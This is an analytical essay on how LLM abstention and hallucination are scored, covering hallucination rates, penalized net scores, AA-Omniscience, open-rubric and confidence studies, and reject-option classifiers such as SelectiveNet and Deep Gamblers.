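The two SimpleQA runs of GPT-5-mini illustrate the threshold. In the first run its F-score was 0.234, so extra answers would raise the score only if more than 11.7% of them were correct. In the second run, which had no penalty for errors, it gave 61.7 more answers per 100 questions but only 5.8 more correct ones, or 9.4% of the extra answers, and its F-score fell to 0.220. If 12% of the extra answers had been correct, the F-score would have risen slightly, despite 54 more errors per 100 questions.

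An F-score can also barely change when a model's behaviour changes a lot. Two versions of Zhang and colleagues' search agent had RA-F1 scores of 0.556 and 0.561, although one abstained on 1% of questions and the other on 34%. The more cautious version answered 47% of the questions correctly instead of 55%, and 19% wrongly instead of 44%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, its net score would be about 28, compared with about 12 for the other version.

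### The "hallucination rate"

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is W / (W + A), with partially correct answers also included in the denominator. Among the questions that a model failed to get right, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The rate is meant to measure how a model handles ignorance separately from how much it knows.

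Wanting this is reasonable, but the hallucination rate is a poor target. A model with 50 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. Changing a single response has the following effect.

| Change to one response | New hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Abstention becomes a wrong answer | 11/50 = 22% |
| Abstention becomes a correct answer | 10/49 = 20.4% |
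| Wrong answer becomes a correct answer | 9/49 = 18.4% |
| Wrong answer becomes an abstention | 9/50 = 18% |

Answering a question that the model used to decline makes the rate worse even if the answer is right. And a developer who wants to get rid of an error does better to replace it with an abstention than with the correct answer. (If a model makes no errors at all, extra correct answers leave its rate at zero.)

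The effect is serious when the changes are larger. Suppose the model learns the answers to 30 of the 40 questions it used to decline, and still makes the same 10 errors. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, and its hallucination rate rises from 20% to 50%. A reader who saw only the hallucination rate would think the model had become less reliable.

One advantage of the rate over the areas under the risk-coverage curves is that a developer can't improve it by adding easy questions that the model gets right, because correct answers don't enter the formula. But for the same reason, the rate ignores lucky guesses. If a model guesses on questions where it has an even chance of being right, about half of those guesses are left out of the calculation.

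On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, had the highest net score despite a hallucination rate of around 50%.

Evaluators also use the name "hallucination rate" for different quantities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI measured a rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, while Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51%. The two figures come from different evaluations, so one can't be used to correct the other. Even a single set of results can produce several rates. At 60 answers in the running example, the generalized risk is 13%, the selective risk is 21.7% and the hallucination rate is 24.5%.

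### The same system under each score

The next table applies the scores to the running example, using expected counts. The two net scores repeat the earlier results for comparison.

| Questions answered | Precision | Hallucination rate | Net score, λ = 3 | Net score, λ = 1 | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | **0%** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | **95%** | 1.2% | 16 | 18 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 87.5% | 7.7% | **20** | 30 | 0.50 |
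| 60 | 78.3% | 24.5% | 8 | **34** | 0.59 |
| 80 | 68.8% | 55.6% | −20 | 30 | **0.61** |
| 100 | 57% | 100% | −72 | 14 | 0.57 |

The best number of answers for this system is 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80, depending on the column, and would be 100 under plain accuracy. So an evaluator who reports that one model is "better at knowing when to abstain" based on one column may only have found a model whose tendency to abstain suits that column.

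The table also shows that a good policy can have a hallucination rate well above zero. For a user who considers an error as harmful as a correct answer is helpful, the best policy is to answer 60 questions, with a hallucination rate of 24.5%. Lowering the rate to 1.2% would avoid 12 errors but lose 28 correct answers.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, made AA-Omniscience, which reports several of these scores side by side. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or relied on the wording of a particular document. For example, one draft question asked which case had "addressed remoteness of damage in contract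 law", which has many possible answers. The revised version asked for a Privy Council case from 2020.

Artificial Analysis also tried the questions on leading models to ensure that the final set was hard enough. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) announcement reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, but the same models would have received higher net scores on an easier set.

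Each model answers without search or other tools. The prompt asks for a short answer and tells the model to be clear if it doesn't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It doesn't mention a penalty of 1 or a threshold of 50%. A model could reasonably read the prompt as a request to answer only when certain, and would then score lower than it could. The next section covers how models respond to an explicit penalty.

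A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, classifies each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or an abstention. For a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source is an abstention. Partially correct answers score 0 in the net score, the same as abstentions, so a model with a rough estimate of the value can avoid a penalty by giving a less precise answer. This seems fair for coal coke, but the line between partially correct and incorrect can be strict. The grading instructions treat "1.5" as incorrect when the right answer is version "1.5.0" of a software library.

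A model can also avoid the penalty by hedging. In one of the grading examples, a model says it doesn't know who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment, but that it might have been either of two named people. Under the instructions, this counts as an abstention even though one of the names is right, and it presumably would if both were wrong. So a developer could lower a model's hallucination rate by training it to open uncertain answers with a disclaimer, even if it went on to make the same guesses. The warning would help some users, but others would still copy down the name.

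In the first results, from November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right. Their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which put Grok 4 about 10 points ahead on the net score. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, despite an accuracy of only 36%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%, and an accuracy of 16%. Those figures imply a net score of about −6, which is lower than the 0 it would have received for abstaining on every question.

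Jackson and colleagues argue that models like Haiku, which have less factual knowledge but abstain more often, may suit systems that can pass a question to a search tool. This is a good reason to report the hallucination rate separately. However, the value of such a model depends on what the search tool finds, and AA-Omniscience tests models without search tools.

### The figures for autumn 2026

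In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which drops questions that had become too easy and has 3,000 questions. Its results aren't comparable with those from the earlier version. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, two Google models had the lowest hallucination rates, Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra also had the second-highest accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

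These rates say little without the accuracy figures. A net score S (as a fraction, with a penalty of 1) and a hallucination rate h together determine the share of correct answers:

C / N = (S + h) / (1 + h).

Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. The formula gives accuracies of about 59% for Carbon and 65% for Opus. The leaderboard lists an accuracy of 68% for Fable 5.1, which implies a hallucination rate of about 69%. The table shows how the three models' responses would score under other rules, based on these figures. Because the published numbers are rounded, the results could be off by a point or two, and by more in the last column.

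| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | F-score | Net score, λ = 0.5 | Net score, λ = 1 | Net score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 0.72 | 56 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 0.72 | 57 | 48 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 0.72 | 57 | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, Carbon has the highest net score with a penalty of 1, and the F-score doesn't distinguish the three models. They are effectively tied with the penalty of 0.5 that Jackson and colleagues suggested, but Carbon is far ahead with a penalty of 3. The last column probably overstates Carbon's lead, since the other two might abstain more if told about the heavier penalty. Still, Carbon gives roughly a quarter as many wrong answers as either of the others, but also 6 to 9 fewer correct answers per 100 questions. I think the first two columns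 show this tradeoff better than any single score in the table.

Changes in how often a model abstains can also shift its net score substantially without any new knowledge. When GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, the hallucination rate on the first version of the test fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose only modestly. For a model that gets 60% of the questions right, the same drop would turn about 16 errors per 100 questions into abstentions and add about 16 points to the net score.

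### Abstention inside a composite index

Artificial Analysis also combines nine benchmarks into an overall Intelligence Index, which developers and the press use to rank models. The index currently gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to 1 minus the hallucination rate, and it doesn't include the net score. A system that never answered would therefore get 5 of the index's 100 points, slightly more than the 4.8 that Gemini 4 Argon gets with its hallucination rate of 4%.

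Combining the two parts restores some reason to answer. In the running example they add up to 8.1 points at 40 answers, 8.5 at 60 and 7.7 at 80, so the best policy is the same as with a penalty of 1. But the threshold moves as a model improves. For a model with accuracy c and hallucination rate h, one more answer raises the combined score only if

p > 1 / (3 − 2c − h).

The threshold is one third for a system that answers nothing, about 58% at Gemini 4 Carbon's figures, and 84% at Claude Opus 5.5's. At Claude Fable 5.1's figures it is roughly 100%, so even an answer certain to be correct, to a question the model now declines, would add nothing to the index. Unlike the F-score, which rewards weak models for guessing, this combination rewards abstaining by strong models that already guess a lot.

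The amounts are small but can matter near the top of the ranking. Carbon gets about 2 points more than Opus from hallucination rates alone, and their overall scores, 60 and 59, differ by about 1.

### Questions that have no answer

All the scores so far are meant for questions that have a correct answer. Some benchmarks also include unanswerable questions. Abstention recall is the share of these that the model declines to answer. A model that declines every question gets 100% recall, so evaluators often add abstention precision, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, and take the harmonic mean of the two.

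The baseline for this abstention F1 depends on the mix of questions. If a fraction u of them are unanswerable, a system that never answers scores 2u / (1 + u), which is 0.67 when half are unanswerable and 0.95 when nine tenths are. The threshold works as it does for the ordinary F-score, so a system should decline when the probability that the question is unanswerable exceeds half its current abstention F1.

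A less obvious flaw is that the measure treats every answerable question as one the system should answer, even when the system doesn't know the answer. Suppose we add 25 unanswerable questions to the running example and the system declines 20 of them. If it also declines the 40 ordinary questions it is least sure about, its abstention precision is 20/60 and its abstention F1 is 0.47. If it answers all 100 ordinary questions instead, its abstention precision is 100% and its abstention F1 is 0.89, although its errors on those questions rise from 13 to 43.

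*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), examines abstention alongside accuracy rather than relying on one such figure. Its 20 datasets include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing context and outdated information. Training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where that training is meant to help. Accuracy alone would not have shown this loss. Because the models date from 2025 or earlier, the result is better evidence for measuring abstention and accuracy separately than for how current models behave.

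The Distributional Correctness Score, which Burns proposed in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025), uses the probabilities that a model assigns to all the available options, including "I don't know". Suppose two models each put 60% on the correct option. The first puts the remaining 40% on a wrong option, and the second puts it on "I don't know". A score based on the top choice is the same for both, while Burns's score is higher for the second. In tests of six models on 12 adapted benchmarks, every model scored below zero on half of the benchmarks.

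The method needs a fixed list of options and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide. It also produces a single number, so somebody still has to decide how to weigh probability on a wrong answer against probability on the right one.

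## What models do when told how they will be scored

The AA-Omniscience prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model that judges its own knowledge well can still answer too often or too rarely for the scoring rule. An evaluator can avoid this by stating the rule in the prompt, though models differ a lot in how much they respond to it.

### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring models on accuracy alone teaches them to guess, since any answer with a chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". They checked ten benchmarks used on popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points out of 10 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply containing some false statements could earn 5 or 6. A separate hallucination benchmark can't do much to discourage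 guessing if most of the scores developers care about still reward it.

They propose an open rubric, which states the scoring rule inside the question. For example, they suggest telling the model that correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers −1, "hence abstain if <50% likely to be correct". When the metric is plain accuracy, they would tell the model that only correct answers earn credit and invite its best guess. A model that follows both instructions can score well on accuracy without also guessing when wrong answers are penalized.

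Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects developers' incentives by asking which kinds of scoring would make a simple method for reducing hallucinations look worthwhile. In this method, the model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. They ran the method on all the SimpleQA questions with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

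Without a stated rule, the consistency check reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. The published scores imply that its wrong answers fell much further, from about 44% of all questions to 14%. The other three models also lost accuracy, by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer looking only at accuracy would have rejected the method for every model.

The next table gives the net scores with a penalty of 1, with and without the consistency check and the open rubric.

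| Model | Neither | Open rubric only | Consistency check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped every model, but the consistency check helped Gemini and GPT-5 more than stating the rule did. The check also improved every score when the model didn't know about the penalty. So the penalty makes the check worth adopting here, even if the evaluator keeps the rule hidden.

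The open rubric matters more at a penalty of zero, where it removes the conflict with accuracy. With the rubric, the method raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points for all four models. However, because abstaining is pointless without a penalty, this version of the method had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. Some of the gain presumably comes from having two attempts.

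Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9, which put the abstention threshold at 75% and 90%. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so each would have done better by never answering.

### Prompts that barely change behaviour

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker response in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They built a test called RiskEval and ran ten models on three sets of questions: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very hard test covering many academic fields; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The prompt stated the scoring rule, with penalties of up to 100 points for an error, and allowed the model to reply "ABSTAIN".

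At a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. Yet abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose. The models' stated confidence also barely changed, as it should, because a heavier penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Wang and colleagues then told the models to use that confidence to decide whether to answer, but this made almost no difference.

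Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, ran a similar test on 11 models before studying training under penalties. They used penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100, plus a version with no stated penalty, and told the models to maximize their expected reward. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained in any of about 70,000 responses, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong.

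The same prompt had some effect on GPQA. GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Both sets of questions offered "I don't know" as a fifth option, so the format can't explain why no model chose it on MedQA. GPT-4o still abstained far too rarely. At a penalty of 100, it answered 79% of these very hard questions, when only near-certainty would have justified answering.

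In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) made abstaining the only right choice. They removed the correct option from medical multiple-choice questions and added "I abstain", presented as a safety-critical decision with clinical consequences. Models still rarely chose it, even when they couldn't see the question. This is weak evidence of how models respond to a particular number of points, but it suggests that they have a strong habit of picking a substantive option on medical exams.

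### How much the numbers matter

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the scoring rule more finely. Their main experiments used PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. In the results described here, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost β points, and an abstention earned γ points. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being correct exceeds (β + γ) / (1 + β).

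The table shows some of the results for the model they call GPT-5 mini. (Their appendix gives an identifier for GPT-5.5, so the name may be wrong.)

| Points for a wrong answer | Points for abstaining | Abstention threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None stated | 0% | 87.8% | 49.6% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 76.7% | 44.9% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 73.7% | 43.5% |
| −1 | None stated | 50% | 84.8% | 48.6% |
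| −1 | 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 40.0% |

Mentioning a reward for abstaining clearly reduced coverage, but the size of the reward hardly mattered. With a penalty of 1, a reward of 0.2 reduced coverage by 16 points, and quadrupling the reward reduced it by only 4 more points. The model also responded to the wording in ways that contradict the payoffs, answering more questions under the rule with an 80% threshold and no penalty than under the rule with a 60% threshold and a penalty of 1.

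Extreme payoffs produced the same pattern. With an abstention reward of 0.4, raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left selective risk at about 42%, although at a penalty of 100 the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. Raising the abstention reward to 40 with the penalty at 1 lowered selective risk to 28.5%. Under that rule, however, the best policy is never to answer, because even a correct answer earns only 1 point.

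Other parts of the prompt mattered more than the size of the reward. The full I-CALM prompt asks for a confidence report, states the payoffs and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With a penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.4, the model answered 56% of the questions. Removing the principles raised this to 68%, while removing the request for a confidence report lowered it to 25%. The best policy is the same in all three cases because neither change affects the payoffs.

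Zong and colleagues checked which answers the model was withholding by making it give its best guess after each "I don't know". With the full prompt, the model withheld 64% of its wrong answers and gave 81% of its correct ones, so its abstentions were far from random. Ranking its answers to a simpler prompt by stated confidence worked slightly better at the same coverage, withholding 66% of the wrong answers and keeping 82% of the correct ones. The full prompt was more useful for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. With it, that model withheld 69% of its wrong answers and gave 81% of its correct ones, compared with 64% of each for the confidence ranking.

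GPT-5 mini earned an average of 0.34 points per question with the full prompt and 0.24 without the principles. Both are below the 0.40 it would have earned under the same rule by abstaining on every question.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Kalai and colleagues tested whether a method for reducing errors improved the score, and Zong and colleagues tested whether models abstained on the right questions. Wang and colleagues compared each decision with the best one for the stated penalty. A model that abstains a little more when it should abstain much more can do well on the first two tests and badly on the third. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, the four models that improved at a penalty of 1 scored lower at penalties of 3 and 9 than they would have by always abstaining, similar to the failure in RiskEval.

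The type of question probably also affects how models respond to scoring instructions. SimpleQA and PopQA ask for isolated facts, and "I don't know" is a natural reply to an obscure one. Models responded least to the instructions on tests that resemble exams, where they can work towards an answer or choose one from a list. GPT-5-mini left 63% of SimpleQA questions unanswered without any instruction about scoring. On HLE, at penalties of 10 or more, its decisions agreed with its own stated confidence only 26% of the time, mostly because it answered when it should have abstained. Both results come from the same model, so differences between models can't explain the contrast.

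The prompts also encouraged different behavior. RiskEval stated the penalty but not the threshold, and it asked the model to "provide your best answer", which could reasonably be read as a request to answer. I-CALM's prompt let the model offer a best guess after saying "I don't know", and this may have made it more likely to abstain. In the earlier experiment with Gemma 3 27B, rewording a prompt made abstention frequent instead of rare, which also suggests that wording explains much of the difference.

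Nobody has run all of these prompts on the same models and questions, so it is uncertain how much each factor contributes. None of the studies covers the models released in autumn 2026, which may follow a stated rule more closely. Still, Mohamadi and colleagues' claim that prompts can't override a model's training is too strong, because prompts can greatly change how often a model abstains. The evidence that prompts can set the abstention rate to a chosen level is poor.

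### Knowing the odds and acting on them

A model can do badly under a stated penalty because it misjudges its chance of being right, or because it judges that chance well but answers even when it is too low. In the running example with a penalty of 3, misjudging one group of questions lowered the score from 20 to 8. Judging every question correctly but still answering all 100 would lower the score from 20 to −72.

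Wang and colleagues separated these two problems by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence afterwards, as an external program could. The table shows some of their HLE results at penalties of 10 or more. They divided the scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties. A system that never answered would score 0.

| Model | Model's own decisions | Threshold applied to stated confidence |
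|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The improvement from the first column to the second is what each model lost by not acting on its stated confidence. The remaining loss comes from overconfidence, which led the program to release answers that weren't reliable enough given the penalty. Failing to act on stated confidence accounts for about five sixths of GPT-5-mini's total loss but only about two fifths of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so a better decision rule would leave most of Gemini's loss in place.

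Even with the threshold applied, all ten models scored below zero on HLE, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. These figures show that a model's stated confidence can be used to make it abstain on a very hard test, which is easier than choosing the right questions to answer. The results are more encouraging on GPQA, where GPT-5-mini's score, averaged over all penalties, rose from 0.25 to 0.32. On GSM8K, the threshold slightly lowered the score of GPT-5-nano, which reported an average confidence of 81% on problems it nearly always got right.

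Stated confidence is also an imperfect measure of what a model knows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have a better internal estimate that it doesn't state. A decision that looks inconsistent with a stated confidence of 80% might then be consistent with the internal estimate.

Models' written reasoning also provides evidence about this problem, though it needs careful interpretation. Mohamadi and colleagues describe a GSM8K question on which DeepSeek-V3 faced a penalty of 5. The question gives one person's salary and pay rise and asks for the later total of two people's salaries. The model wrote that the second person's rise was unclear and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave that reply in the required format. After that, it answered 99,076.92, which is wrong according to the benchmark.

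The model didn't follow its own advice. But its answer is correct if both salaries rose by 40%, which is a sensible reading, so the answer key may be wrong. The first person earned $40,000, which was 30% more than the second, so the second earned $30,769. Raising both by 40% gives $56,000 and $43,077, or $99,077 in total.

Errors in the answer key matter more as penalties rise. Suppose a perfect model answers 100 questions and the key is wrong on one of them. With a penalty of 100, the model would score 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get for never answering. A negative score on an easy test with a huge penalty is therefore weak evidence of recklessness, unless somebody has checked the key. This matters much less for SimpleQA with a penalty of 3, because the models made far too many errors for a few bad keys to explain.

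### Negative marking in human exams

Multiple-choice exams raised a similar problem long before language models existed. Many deduct 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer, where k is the number of options, so that a random guess gains nothing on average. With four options, the penalty is one third of a point, so answering raises a student's expected score only if the chance of being right is above 25%. A student who can rule out even one option should therefore answer.

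Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) showed in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that, under this kind of marking, answering is always at least as good as leaving a blank for a rational student who wants the highest expected score. Real students may misjudge their chances or dislike the risk of losing points, and they then lose marks for reasons unrelated to the subject.

Suppose two students are each certain of 60 answers out of 100, can narrow another 20 questions down to two options, and know nothing about the rest. One answers only the 60 and scores 60. The other also guesses on the 20. If a wrong answer loses a third of a point, each guess gains 0.5 − 0.5/3, or one third of a point, on average. The second student can expect about 67 points with the same knowledge.

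Later experiments found this effect in practice. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), Baldiga gave people history questions from a US college admissions test. Everyone answered every question when wrong answers carried no penalty. When there was a small penalty and the instructions presented the task as an official test, women skipped more questions than men who knew as much and were as confident. Differences in risk attitudes explained less than half of this gap.

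A penalized score for a language model also mixes knowledge with willingness to guess. With an open rubric and no penalty, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were nearly level on SimpleQA, at 0.50 and 0.49. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 led by 0.22 to 0.18. A reader who saw only the second pair might conclude that Grok 4 knew more. Publishing the zero-penalty score alongside the others, as Kalai and colleagues do, makes that mistake less likely. Unlike the cautious student, however, the models usually err by answering too often when the penalty for errors is high.

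Budescu and Bar-Hillel concluded that examiners should simply count correct answers, the practice that Kalai and colleagues want to change for language models. The two recommendations are compatible because people rely on a chatbot's answers but not on a student's exam answers. An examiner wants to measure what the student knows, while an evaluator also needs to measure how willing the chatbot is to guess.

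### Users who don't state a threshold

Kalai and colleagues accept that tests with a stated scoring rule are further from ordinary use, where people almost never add one to a question. But the harm from an error varies with the setting, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. If an evaluator chooses a penalty and hides it, the test favors whichever model happens to have a suitable level of caution. Stating the rule removes that luck and rewards models that can adjust their caution to the penalty.

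This is a good defence of open rubrics as a fair test, but it doesn't make the test realistic. A model asked about a drug dose needs to recognise for itself that an error could be serious, which it doesn't have to do when given an open rubric. Kalai and colleagues suggest that hidden rules suited to each context could measure this ability, though they note that the harms are hard to assess. Their experiment also doesn't test whether a model would learn to abstain properly when it sees a rubric but keep guessing when it doesn't.

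Open rubrics are more directly relevant to companies that build products on a model, because a company can put a threshold in its system prompt. The I-CALM results suggest that it shouldn't expect the model to apply the threshold accurately, so it would need to measure coverage and errors on its own questions, and again whenever it changed the prompt's wording. If the model's reported confidence proved reliable on those questions, the company could apply the threshold in its own software instead.

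## Classifiers trained with a reject option

Researchers have long tried to train classifiers to abstain by including the value of abstaining in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The classifier then learns its answers and its rejections (the usual term for abstentions in this literature) together, whereas applying a threshold to a finished model's confidence doesn't change the model. The best-known designs for such classifiers date from 2019, and later tests raise doubts about how much the learned rejections add.

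### Three goals and one rule

Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule is to abstain when the chance of error exceeds a cut-off, whether the designer sets a fixed penalty for each rejection, a limit on selective risk or a limit on abstention. The designer finds the cut-off differently for each goal. The table applies all three goals to the running example of 100 questions.

| Goal | What the designer sets | Cut-off on the chance of error | Questions answered |
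|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | A rejection costs a quarter as much as an error | 25% | 40 |
| Limited risk | Selective risk of at most 15% | 40%, answering 4 of the 20 questions at the cut-off | 44 |
| Limited abstention | Coverage of at least 60% | 40%, answering all 20 questions at the cut-off | 60 |

If a correct answer has a loss of 0 and an error has a loss of 1, an error penalty of λ corresponds to a rejection cost of 1 / (1 + λ), so the first row is equivalent to λ = 3.

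With a fixed cost, the designer knows the cut-off before seeing any cases. With a coverage target or a risk ceiling, the cut-off depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the 20 easiest questions disappear, leaving 80. Under the fixed cost, the system still answers the 20 questions that it has an 80% chance of getting right. To keep its coverage at 60%, it has to answer 48 questions, and its selective risk rises from 21.7% to 35%. Under the 15% risk ceiling, it can't answer any, because even its surest answers have a 20% chance of being wrong.

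All three rules need only a correct ranking of the cases. A classifier with accurate class probabilities provides one, since its highest class probability for each case is its chance of being right. So a separate rejection output can help only if it ranks cases better than those probabilities do, or if training it also improves the classifier.

### A fixed cost of rejecting

The fixed-cost loss is hard to minimize directly because it changes in jumps. A tiny adjustment to the classifier usually leaves every decision unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smoother function chosen so that minimizing it leads to the same decisions as minimizing the original loss.

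One surrogate for two classes has the classifier output a number f between −1 and 1. The sign gives the predicted class, and zero means reject. The loss is 1 − |f| for a correct prediction and 1 + λ|f| for a wrong one. If the prediction has probability p of being correct, the expected loss is

1 − |f| × (p − λ(1 − p)).

Moving f away from zero reduces the expected loss only if p is above λ / (1 + λ), which is Chow's threshold. Rejecting a case gives a loss of 1. The classifier can do better than that by answering when p is above the threshold, so it doesn't learn to reject everything. Answering when p is below the threshold gives an expected loss above 1, so it doesn't learn to answer everything either.

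These protections fail if the designer sets an extreme rejection cost. When the cost is zero, rejecting everything is optimal. With K classes, the best guess is wrong at most 1 − 1/K of the time, so rejecting is never optimal if its cost exceeds that fraction of the error cost. For two classes, the limit is half the error cost.

Franc and colleagues describe several methods of this type, mostly based on support vector machines and boosting, two older kinds of classifier. The main practical drawback of these methods is that the designer fixes the penalty for rejection before training, so a user who wants a different penalty has to retrain the classifier.

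### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, replaced the rejection cost with a target coverage. Their neural network has shared layers and three outputs: a class prediction, a selection score between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary class prediction that serves only for training. The first two outputs share the loss

selective risk + 32 × (coverage shortfall)²,

where the shortfall is the target coverage minus the actual coverage, or zero if the network meets the target.

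Without the second term, the network could reduce its loss by selecting only a few very easy cases. With a target of 70%, selecting almost nothing adds about 15.7 to the loss, while a shortfall of 2 percentage points adds only 0.01. The formula has no penalty for coverage above the target, but extra answers bring harder cases into the selective risk, which pushes coverage back down towards the target.

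The auxiliary output keeps the network from overfitting to a poorly chosen 70% of the training set. This might otherwise happen because the network can't yet tell easy cases from hard ones early in training. The auxiliary output has to classify every case, and its loss gets half the total weight, so the shared layers keep learning from the cases the selection score rejects. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026), a paper in the same line of work, gives the same reason for including an auxiliary output.

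Coverage on new images can still miss the target. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 70% coverage answered 77% of the test images, and one trained for 95% answered 91%. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by resetting the selection threshold on a separate set of images, which don't need labels. By their bound, 2,000 images are enough to bring coverage within about 3 points of the target with 95% confidence.

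### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat each case as a horse race. The classifier has one unit of money, which it can spread over the m classes or partly hold back. Money on the correct class is multiplied by a payoff o, money on the other classes is lost, and the reserve comes back unchanged. Training maximizes the average of

log(o × b + r),

where b is the share on the correct class and r is the reserve. The logarithm makes near-ruin very costly, so it pays to hold money back when unsure.

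With two classes and a payoff of 1.5, a classifier that assigns 90% probability to one class does best by betting 70% of its money on that class and keeping 30% in reserve. At 70% probability it should bet only 10%, and below 67% it should keep everything. For a payoff of o, betting is worthwhile only when the probability of the best class exceeds 1/o, so 1/o acts like an abstention threshold. After training, the reserve serves as the rejection score, and a user can choose any coverage by setting a threshold on it.

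The payoff has to lie between 1 and m, the number of classes. If it is below 1, even a winning bet returns less than money held in reserve, so the best policy is to bet nothing. There is no reason to hold money back if the payoff is above m, because spreading it evenly over all the classes guarantees a profit.

That condition makes the best policy sensible, but training may not reach it. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, networks that Liu and colleagues trained from scratch with a payoff below 6.3 ended up rejecting everything. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 10%, which is below 1/o for any payoff o under 10, so its best policy is to reject everything. Once it does, it almost stops learning, because the gradient on the correct class shrinks with the amount bet on that class. With a payoff of 3, a network that keeps 99% in reserve and spreads the rest across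 the classes gets less than a three-hundredth of the gradient it had when it split its bet equally among the classes and the reserve.

Liu and colleagues avoided this collapse by training with the ordinary classification loss for the first 100 passes through the data, so that the network learned to make useful predictions before it could earn credit for abstaining. Their best single model used a payoff of 2.2, well within the range where training otherwise collapses.

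The table shows the error rates that the two 2019 papers reported on CIFAR-10, counting only the images each system answered. The plain classifier uses its highest class probability as its confidence score.
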